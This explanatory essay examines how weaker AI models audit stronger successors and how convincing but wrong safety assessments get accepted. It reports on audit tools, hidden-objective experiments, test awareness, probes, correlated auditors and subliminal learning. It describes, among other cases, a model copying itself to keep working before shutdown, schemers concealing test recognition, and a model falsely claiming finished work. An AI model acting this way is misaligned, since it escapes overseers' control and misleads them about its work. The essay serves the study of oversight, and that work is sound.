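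For a verifier, the biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody tried the method on a model known to hide its aims. The audit did look for deception, and the rule about test awareness gives some protection. But in the related experiments on open models, the judge gave its worst rating to a model that announced unprompted that it was being tested, and could give its best to one that noticed and kept quiet. A scheming checkpoint might therefore have learned to behave well in the audit while keeping its hidden aim. Nothing in the results suggests that Opus did this, but a score of 65 percent can't rule it out.

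Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Later training could weaken the new behaviour, and an audit done beforehand would then be out of date when developers deployed the model.

This kind of work will probably get harder with more capable models. Agents can only fix failures that someone has learned to measure, and a new model may fail in ways too rare or too new to have a benchmark. One proposed remedy is to train a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict which failures the next generation is likely to have.

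The research would probably also slow down. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each training run takes 30 minutes, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

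## Weaker models as auditors, and the flaws they may share with the successor

Sonnet 5 raised the Opus 4.8 checkpoint's score on an automated audit, so the evidence of improvement is only as reliable as the audit. An alignment audit searches a finished model for misaligned behaviour or hidden goals. In the chain of trust, it is Agent N's last chance to find a problem before developers deploy Agent N+1.

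### How an audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates most of an audit. It uses three models: the target under examination, an auditor that tries to make the target misbehave, and a judge that grades what happened. An audit goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hospital asks an AI system to review a difficult case. The files include a memo in which administrators reveal that they monitor the system's recommendations and will shut down any system that prefers expensive treatments.
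2. The auditor plays the hospital. It writes the target's instructions, invents the patient files and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool. The target could switch off the monitoring by editing a configuration file.
3. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. It can also write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue.
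4. The judge reads the transcript, picks out the important passages and scores the target on 36 default measures, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri examines only what the target writes and does. Some auditors also get tools for searching the target's training data or reading its internal activity.

Early versions of the Petri auditor asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios and gave up too easily. Anthropic also found that current models weren't good at inventing a strategy from scratch and did best with specific instructions from a person. Agent N might therefore be better at carrying out an audit than at deciding what to look for. Petri's scores depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, so they are mainly useful for comparing models, and a deception score of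 0.1 doesn't mean there is a 10 percent chance that the target is deceptive.

### Which models audit which

Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 audited a range of models, including the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. So weaker models already audit stronger ones, though the gaps in capability are small. The judges were Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so Opus 4.5 graded its own transcripts as well as those of other models.

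Smaller developers may use an auditor that is stronger than their own model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an audit of Beam, an open-weight model, in which an unnamed "frontier model" served as both auditor and judge. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with other open-weight models, so the auditor was probably more capable. The results therefore show little about how well a weaker auditor would perform.

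In fact-checking, at least, a modest difference in ability doesn't seem to matter much. The agents in *DeepFact* (2026) checked claims separately, then each reviewed another's verdicts. Weaker agents reviewing stronger ones did about as well as the reverse, apparently because the available evidence limited them more than their skill at weighing it did. But none of these agents was trying to hide anything.

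An auditor can also fail by refusing the task. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 refused so often when auditing for harmful compliance that it left usable results only from audits where it had a real codebase to work with. A verifier trained to avoid harmful topics might be unable to test whether its successor avoids them.

### Games with a hidden objective

Researchers have since run the kind of test that OpenAI proposed in 2023, in which an auditor examines a deliberately misaligned model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers taught a model about exploitable errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model began doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things it had not been rewarded for. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

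Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

Anthropic then gave AI agents the same task. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools succeeded 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. If each attempt had an independent 13 percent chance of success, just four attempts would include a right answer 43 percent of the time. So the agents probably shared many of their errors, or the pooling step often failed to pick out a right answer.

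A single planted objective is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess.

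The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target at length and then named ten candidate behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Auditor and target | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 game | Three teams with weights and training data, one without | 3 of 4 teams |
| One AI agent, 2025 game | Chat, data analysis, interpretability | 13% |
| Many AI agents pooled, 2025 game | The same | 42% |
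| Haiku 4.5, all AuditBench models | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Haiku 4.5, all AuditBench models | Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Haiku 4.5, hardest AuditBench models | Average over all tools | 22.2% |

With the best tool, another model wrote many text openings, the target continued each one as plain text instead of in the usual chat format, and the investigator saw all the results. The tool was very effective on models that had learned from documents. But on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

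Agents often failed to use the evidence they had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected outputs. Its internal features pointed to the format of programming-contest tests, which was a direct clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles instead. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard, which supports Wentworth's view that the difficulty is in knowing what to ask.

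These figures are discouraging for verification by a weaker model, because Haiku 4.5 is probably more capable than the models it audited. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than naturally arising flaws, since such narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model. Because every target had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model.

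### Situations the audit did not try

Reflection ran 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios, or 320 in total. If a successor passed 320 audits without a violation, and those audits were independent samples of the situations it would meet in use, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.9 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). That is about 9,000 violations in a million situations. But 20 runs of one scenario are far from independent, and repeating the same 16 scenarios doesn't show how the successor would behave in others.

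Beam's own results depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. It never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight in the scenarios that tested for those behaviours. Its rate for unauthorized persistence was 0.3, but one of the three scenarios produced all of it. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that a copy could finish, usually after acknowledging in its reasoning that this wasn't allowed. Beam must have done this in nearly every run of that scenario to reach a rate of 0.3 across all three.

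Several other models got a clean score of zero in the same scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, but a more capable successor might notice.

The auditor matters as much as the scenario. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a specially trained auditor and lets the target take real actions in a live computing environment, whereas Petri only simulates them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 on a measure of harm and risk under ANCHOR and 13.0 under Petri. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditing model did not eliminate the difference. These results come from a paper promoting its own tool, and they measure willingness to carry out harmful tasks, which is different from scheming. Still, a developer who saw only the Petri score would have badly underestimated that willingness.

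### Targets that recognize the test

Many capable models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic separates the clues that reveal a test into two kinds. Some are part of the scenario, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Others come from mistakes by the auditor, such as creating a user who behaves implausibly or a file that is obviously bait.

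Petri 2.0 is designed to remove these mistakes. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite of any that look unrealistic, and researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognized tests by a median of 47.3 percent. But Anthropic measured recognition by what the models wrote in their reasoning, and it has no concrete evidence about how much unstated recognition fell. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some targets seem to have missed them altogether.

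Reflection compares Beam's safety evaluations with conversations like those of ordinary users, measuring how often Beam mentions being tested in each. Similar rates suggest that the evaluations aren't obviously artificial. Reflection also warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

Discarding the audits in which a target recognizes the test, as Reflection does, can't make audits of a scheming successor reliable, because the successor can hide that it recognizes the test. Suppose it recognizes all 20 audits of a scenario but says so in only 12. Researchers discard those 12, find no violations in the other eight and report a violation rate of zero, even though the successor knew it was being tested in those eight too.

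### Reasoning that an auditor can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor much more evidence. Reflection could tell from Beam's reasoning that Beam had copied itself to finish its job rather than to preserve itself. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the behaviour, but a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer.

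*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) separates several questions that people tend to merge. The reasoning an auditor sees may not reflect the model's underlying computation, and even when it does, the auditor may be unable to judge whether it is correct. In one of the paper's experiments, a monitor reliably detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success wasn't evidence that the reasoning had helped.

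The reasoning may be even less reliable if developers have trained the model not to reveal bad intentions in it.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. This could help with the problem central to Seth and Sankarapu's *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). A model that hides a property throughout an evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, so distinguishing them requires another kind of evidence.

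Linear probes have produced some of the strongest results. They are simple classifiers that learn to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity, such as those that distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones.

Even an accurate probe would not be enough to find a rare lie. Suppose a successor gives one million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 percent of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones will flag 95 deceptive responses and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive, so another method would have to pick them out. Researchers also have to train the probe on examples they already know to be deceptive, and a more capable successor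 might represent its lies differently.

In AuditBench, interpretability tools sometimes helped the investigator succeed. One group of targets included a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can often label, and in 14 with a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. On average, five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of targets, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on the targets trained most strongly against confessing.

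One tool lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. It pushed a target's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, which often made the target confess to misalignment it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Seth and Sankarapu credit interpretability with much of the human teams' success in the 2025 game, but this is hard to establish because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. They also report that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple probes in practice, and they conclude that interpretability is necessary for ruling out hidden objectives but not yet sufficient. That seems right for a verifier too. Internal evidence can be a good reason to reject a successor, but nobody has shown that a lack of such evidence is a good reason to approve one.

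### When auditors miss the same flaws

Developers could add a second auditor to try to catch flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each auditor misses 20 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4 percent of flaws (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they always miss the same flaws, the pair will still miss 20 percent, the same as one auditor alone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. For two auditors with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses:

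P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. By the same reasoning, n equally correlated auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave the equivalent of about two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which two auditors would both miss the same 11 percent of flaws.

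Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' mistakes tend to become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. This is a problem for a chain of trust, because Agent N may well be the existing model most similar to Agent N+1. Anthropic found only slight evidence that some Petri judges favour models from their own family, so the size of the bias probably depends on the task.

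A panel can also agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code, and gave them the reference answers. Across three sets of analyses, the panel identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case, all three judges accepted the claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. A human expert caught the error. The function that measures the text stops at the same null character as the functions that copy it, so there was no overflow. The judges' unanimity was therefore weak evidence that an analysis was correct, though these results don't show that the judges failed because they came from one company.

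Models can also acquire one another's traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the same base model on the lists, and the copy acquired the trait too. Traits associated with misalignment passed between models in the same way.

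The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs with a small enough step moves it towards the other, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers apparently contain a signal that affects only models with nearly the same internal structure.

The effect requires training, so an auditor that only reads its successor's transcripts is not at risk. But developers might train an auditor on a successor's outputs to make it better at auditing, or have Agent N generate training data for Agent N+1. If the models share a base, a hidden aim could pass from one to the other through data that looks harmless to every reviewer. Starting each generation from newly trained weights would mostly prevent this, but developers who release several versions of one base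 model don't have that protection.

### Auditors from outside

One remedy is to use auditors from different developers, since a rival has less reason to overlook a flaw. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic focused on harmful actions in simulated high-stakes situations. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its AI testing tool Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

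Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence has several parts, and that an audit is only as independent as the weakest of them. They ask who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the target, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. If a nonprofit uses one Claude model to audit another, the audit does well on control but badly on shared technology. In their model, adding more auditors from the same family soon stops helping. If half of each auditor's 20 percent miss rate has a common cause, two auditors together miss about 11 percent of flaws, three miss 10.1 percent, and the rate never falls below 10 percent however many are added.

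An auditor from another developer can get below that floor, but it probably won't reach the 4 percent expected under full independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. And a thorough outside audit needs access to the weights, which a developer may be reluctant to give a competitor.

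People share none of an AI auditor's components, although they may struggle with the same hard cases. They aren't very good at finding flaws unaided. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to get a model to fail. On average, 4.0 percent of their attempts succeeded when they worked alone and 14.2 percent with AI assistance, and 35 never succeeded either way. People are probably more useful for confirming what an AI auditor finds, as with the null characters, than for searching by themselves.

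Simple programs are more independent still. A log kept on a separate machine can show whether a successor sent data to an unknown address, and it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The log has to be out of the successor's reach, or a scheming successor could edit it. Reflection is also having Beam run a real vending business in its New York office, with spending limits and human approval of bank transfers enforced outside the model. Checks like these provide reliable evidence of what a system did or tried to do. They can't show what it would do with more power, so they can supplement an AI auditor but not replace one.

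### What "I cannot tell" is worth

An auditor that can't reach a verdict could report that. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 successors are scheming, and an auditor may approve, reject or declare itself unable to tell:

| Auditor's answer | Safe successors | Scheming successors | Share scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 630 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Cannot tell | 225 | 45 | 16.7% |
| Reject | 45 | 50 | 52.6% |

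Here the option to answer "I cannot tell" is very valuable, because it keeps the doubtful cases out of the approved group. If developers also deployed those cases, 5.5 percent of the deployed successors would be scheming instead of 0.8 percent. The answer is also mild evidence of danger, since it raises the chance of scheming from 10 to 16.7 percent. However, developers also hold back 225 safe successors.

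The benefit depends on the auditor being unsure about the right cases. A skilful schemer would try to look ordinary, which could move it from the middle row to the top row. Nobody seems to have measured how well current auditors recognize their own limits. AuditBench doesn't test this, because the investigator had to name ten candidates in every run, even when it had found little.

Reflection's procedure has a version of this answer for single audits, dropping runs in which the target never reached the decision or the evidence was missing. This is reasonable as long as nobody counts those runs as passes. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a good rule for this, "unknown scope is not coverage", and would have auditors state what they examined and left out. Agent N might then honestly report that it found no sign of scheming in 16 kinds of situation, discarded a third of the runs because the successor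 recognized the test, and cannot tell what the successor would do in charge of a data centre. Developers would still have to decide whether to deploy the successor, and an auditor that often gives this answer will be under pressure to give a more convenient one.

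## How convincing but wrong safety assessments get accepted

Before developers deploy Agent N+1, someone has to combine the audits, debates and experiments into a single judgement of how dangerous it is. That judgement could be badly wrong even if everyone involved is honest.

### A failure that needs no scheming

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) uses a simplified model of the future with two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly human-level and can dramatically speed up research, including AI research. The second is superintelligence, which Wentworth thinks would very probably kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems. Developers hope the early AI will solve those problems for them.

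In the scenario Wentworth considers typical, a company builds the early AI and its alignment team has it work on aligning superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, which looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The team accepts the solution because all its experience is with weaker systems and it can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

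The early AI in this story has no hidden aim. A researcher with good tools could correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and its solution would still be wrong. Asking it to attack its own proposal might not help either. Wentworth expects arguments that satisfy these particular researchers to be much easier to find than a real solution, so the AI would probably find those first. A sycophantic AI might come up with clever reasons why the team's favourite ideas will work.

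Adding more generations makes the early systems' job harder. Each system has to avoid causing a disaster itself and also get its successor to solve the alignment problems of the generation after that, and so on up to superintelligence.

How much this problem matters depends on how often developers accept convincing but wrong work. Suppose the early AI has a 10 percent chance of scheming successfully and, if it doesn't, developers have a 40 percent chance of accepting a fatally flawed solution. The total risk is 46 percent, and a perfect test for scheming would reduce it only to 40 percent. If the chance of accepting a flawed solution were 5 percent, the total would be 14.5 percent, and the same test would reduce it to 5 percent. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from the later, stronger AI. But he extrapolates from how AI companies behave today and gives no figure for how often a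 competent team would be fooled.

### What goes into an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues give a more detailed account of how a team could be fooled. They call the final estimate of whether Agent N+1 is scheming an "overall safety assessment". The term is broader than "safety case", which usually means a structured argument that a system is safe. An overall safety assessment could also be a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. It could even be implicit in a survey of research staff, such as the one they cite from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

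Early on, AI agents would improve scores, build test scenarios and watch for misbehaviour. People would still choose the targets, decide how far each result applies outside the experiment and judge whether the evidence is enough. Later, agents would invent new metrics and lines of research and write more and more of the assessment. Their assessments might at first look like human ones, then drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. By then, the human researchers would be roughly like a funding body reading reports from the projects it pays for.

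A safety assessment can be wrong because one piece of research it relies on is wrong. For example, an agent might conclude that an honesty test that works on a small model also works on a large one when it doesn't. An assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research is correct, within its stated uncertainty, but someone combines the results badly. Reviewers might catch the first kind of error by reading the study closely, but they could read every study closely and still miss the second kind, because it isn't in any of them.

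An error can also spread from one study to later ones. Researchers at OpenAI devised the measure of how much of a performance gap a student model recovers, and AI agents now optimize for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise such measures themselves soon. If Agent 3 invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later project that tries to raise that score will have the same flaw.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

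Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might assume that the persona selection model, a framework for explaining how AI agents behave, is correct. If it isn't, all ten could be wrong.

They give no figures, but a calculation shows how large the effect could be. It starts with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and assumes that in each study a safe successor always passes and a scheming one passes one time in three. Each pass then favours "not scheming" by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour it by 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.002 percent.

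Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, a scheming successor would pass all ten studies just as a safe one would. Out of 2,000 successors, the 1,000 safe ones pass everything. About 100 of the 1,000 schemers also pass everything because the assumption is false, and almost none of the other 900 do so by luck. So about 9 percent of the 1,100 successors with perfect records are schemers, which is more than 5,000 times the first figure.

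For n studies and a probability q that the assumption is false, the general formula is:

P(scheming | n passes) = s / (1 + s), where s = q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance if all share an assumption that is 10% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
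| 20 | Under 0.0000001% | 9.1% |

A developer who required the risk to be below 1 percent and treated the studies as independent would approve the successor after five passes. But because the studies share an assumption, no number of passes would bring the risk that low. One more study of the same strength that didn't rely on the assumption would lower the risk from 9.1 to 3.2 percent. Research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10 to 1 percent would lower the risk to 1 percent.

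The perfect record is also a reason to doubt the assumption. If the assumption were true, a scheming successor would almost certainly have failed at least one study, so perfect records are more common when the assumption is false. Ten passes raise the probability that it is false from 10 percent to about 18 percent. An assessor who only becomes more confident after ten clean results has overlooked this increase.

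The calculation is easy because the shared assumption is known in advance. In real research, some shared assumptions are obvious, such as two papers' use of the same interpretability technique, but others may go unnoticed. Checking the studies in pairs isn't enough, because three studies that are each wrong half the time can look unrelated in every pair and still all be wrong together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if their errors were independent.

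The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. Many papers might reasonably assume that current models can't do this. If Agent N+1 learns how, those papers all fail at once, even those on quite different subjects.

Safety engineers already have a partial solution in Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how claims depend on each other and how probable they are. A network showing that all ten studies depend on the shared assumption would give the correct figure of 9 percent, but someone has to know to include that assumption. Using fewer studies would also simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses which ones matter, the assessment depends on that agent's choice.

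### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the problem could be worse when AI does the research.

The first is the selection effect described earlier, in which training for reviewers' approval leaves mostly the errors they miss. Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, described a similar effect in Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. He says the same happens to him when he plays too many weak opponents.

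AI agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and experienced reviewers might miss these because they look where people tend to go wrong. For example, models can sometimes identify an author from very subtle clues, so Agent N+1 could recognize a test from the way Agent N writes. Reviewers might never think to check for this, even though it might take only minutes to fix once somebody had thought of it.

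AI-generated research is also likely to contain more shared errors than human research. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and agents trained against the same reward model all pick up its biases.

Reviewers who have to get through thousands of results will probably rush, and people already tend to trust automated systems too readily. A larger body of evidence also has more places for hidden connections between studies. Ten studies form 45 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500, not counting larger groups.

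Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on an argument that no person can follow. It could use concepts that people lack, or a rule of thumb that an agent picked up from patterns in an enormous amount of data. Giving reviewers more time wouldn't help them follow such an argument.

These reasons aren't equally well supported. There is already evidence that models exploit weak judges and share one another's errors, but the claim about arguments beyond human understanding is a prediction about systems that don't exist. Nobody has compared error rates in human and AI alignment research after equally careful review, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research might contain more errors.

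### Why later results may come too late

Developers can't safely rely on later experience to correct an overly optimistic assessment, because by then they may already have deployed a misaligned successor. Even in fields where mistakes do less harm, correction doesn't always work well. In psychology, for example, where hypotheses are hard to test, fewer than half of the findings held up when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies in 2015. A field can also become less reliable over time. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research might be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

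A gradualist would answer that every deployment provides some feedback. If Agent 1 turns out to be less honest than its assessment predicted, developers can find out why before they build Agent 2. This is a good answer for weak systems, whose failures are usually visible and survivable. Irving saw such a failure with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving concluded that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task, and that developers then have to change the data or the method.

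That remedy depends on seeing the failure and having time to respond. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects something like a phase shift as systems pass human ability, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. All the evidence so far comes from below that point. He says debate experiments also reveal little about debates between superhuman systems, because present models can't sustain an argument beyond a couple of exchanges, while people can debate for hours. He accepts that more capable models may generalize better but thinks AI companies rely on this too heavily.

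Auditing methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning could also stop working because of an ordinary design change, even if the successor isn't hiding anything. Wentworth considers what would happen if developers scaled up written reasoning until one model's thoughts resembled the records of an entire society. No person could read more than a tiny fraction of them, and spot checks would miss the context. Some part of this society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned.

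### Replies to the argument

Human researchers could make the same errors, so this argument is partly against alignment research in general rather than automated research. Humans have never aligned a superintelligence, and a human team would also have to make its final judgement without a safe trial. But a comparison with human researchers can only show that automation makes things no worse, not that the resulting assessment is good enough to act on.

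Automation also makes some kinds of discipline easier to enforce. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment failures, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training began. The system then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from the paper. Few human laboratories work under rules that strict. However, the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they could easily have missed some of the same problems. Rules like these are also better at catching departures from a stated method than bad judgement about what a benchmark measures.

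Gradualists also argue that errors can still be found if each successor is only slightly more capable than its verifier. Greenblatt of Redwood Research partly supports this, saying that less capable AIs are generally easier to oversee on a given task.

A small capability gap between verifier and successor doesn't help much with errors that have other causes. The ten studies in the example would mislead even a verifier as capable as the successor if it accepted their shared assumption. Adjacent generations may well share more assumptions than distant ones. Small steps also let a flawed metric spread through more generations before anyone questions it. And if Irving is right about human-level ability, one small step at that level could matter more than several larger ones before it.

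The most promising reply is that a well-aligned research AI would report its own doubts. An AI that knows as much as a good alignment researcher should often be able to tell when it is producing slop. If it wanted to help, it would tell people, and they would hold the successor back. This is close to Greenblatt's idea of broad alignment, in which he wants the first AIs that people rely on to pursue people's interests faithfully even in huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check.

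Developers could not assume that Agent N has this kind of alignment. To check, they would need to judge its work on open-ended tasks, where their judgement is least reliable. Current models often fall short of it even on simpler tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. By giving higher marks to confident work, reviewers may also have unintentionally trained a model to hide its doubts.

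Even a sincere AI can report only the doubts it has. If it has never questioned the assumption behind ten studies, it will honestly report a risk of 0.002 percent. Greenblatt similarly argues that under full deference, where people no longer check the work, the AIs may not know how much effort to put into aligning themselves or their successors, because it is hard to measure when they have done enough. An AI that volunteers its doubts would still at least prevent wrong assessments from being accepted when it knew better than its reviewers.

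### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Developers could start by helping people judge better, for example by choosing and training reviewers more carefully or having agents point out the decisions on which a result depends. They could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues think these measures are worthwhile but probably not enough, because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove.

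Another option is to train agents on an easier task that resembles the hard one. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict their flawed results very well.

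Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, which condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. One agent would regularly write these studies, which are meant to capture what the whole body had established. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate the predictions were. People could then read ten studies instead of 10,000, with fewer connections to keep track of.

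This score rewards faithfulness to the original research, including its mistakes. If 10,000 studies depend on a false assumption, an excellent condensed version will let the second agent predict all their wrong conclusions. A short version could still make the assumption easier for a person to notice, but only if the agent that writes it is willing and able to state the assumption, and the score doesn't directly reward that.

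A more direct test is to plant errors. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents. The researchers then record which kinds of errors the second team misses. They could also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. If the second team finds 40 of 50 planted errors, and also finds 20 errors that nobody planted, the simplest estimate is that the papers contained 25 real errors, five of which remain.

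This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the team caught only 40 percent of the real errors, the 20 it found came from a total of 50, and 30 remain. Real errors could well be harder to find, since training may already have removed the easy ones. Planted errors are therefore better evidence that a review process is weak than that it is strong.

Researchers can also practise on problems with known answers. They could give agents the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project that isn't in their training data, then compare how the agents continue it with what the human team did. To test how well agents combine evidence, researchers could ask them to forecast groups of related events. An agent might estimate the chance of each of ten events well but the chance that all ten happen very badly, which is the error in the example of the ten studies.

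Bowkis and colleagues present these ideas as future research and report no trials of them. Kirgis and colleagues tried something close to the third idea when they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the human experts rejected both results. Chen and colleagues got much better results, but on tasks that benchmarks could score. Their work shows that developers can avoid the problem on some tasks, but not how to solve it on the rest.

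Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both co-wrote the paper, are now trying to work around the problem it describes. In June 2026 they and several colleagues announced Resolution, a nonprofit that will use AI heavily in alignment research and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. They want to combine theory with experiments so that a mistaken idea has to get past two different kinds of check. For example, if an AI agent claimed that a form of debate rewards honesty, researchers could ask for a proof in a simplified mathematical setting, then test whether real models behave as the proof predicts.

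Using two different kinds of check should catch more errors than doing twice as much of one kind, provided that both don't depend on the same mistaken idea. For instance, a bad definition of honesty could go unnoticed in both the proof and the experiment. The founders of Resolution say that their proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, and that they are not confident automation will work in time, even with AIs that aren't scheming. The organization is too new for its results to be evidence for or against the approach.

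### The pressure to accept a favourable verdict

Even a good assessment has to reach people who are willing to act on it. In some variants Wentworth describes, the company's leaders mainly want the alignment team to make the project look safe. In another, everyone acts in good faith, but a large organization ends up replacing the team's solution with a simplified version that doesn't work.

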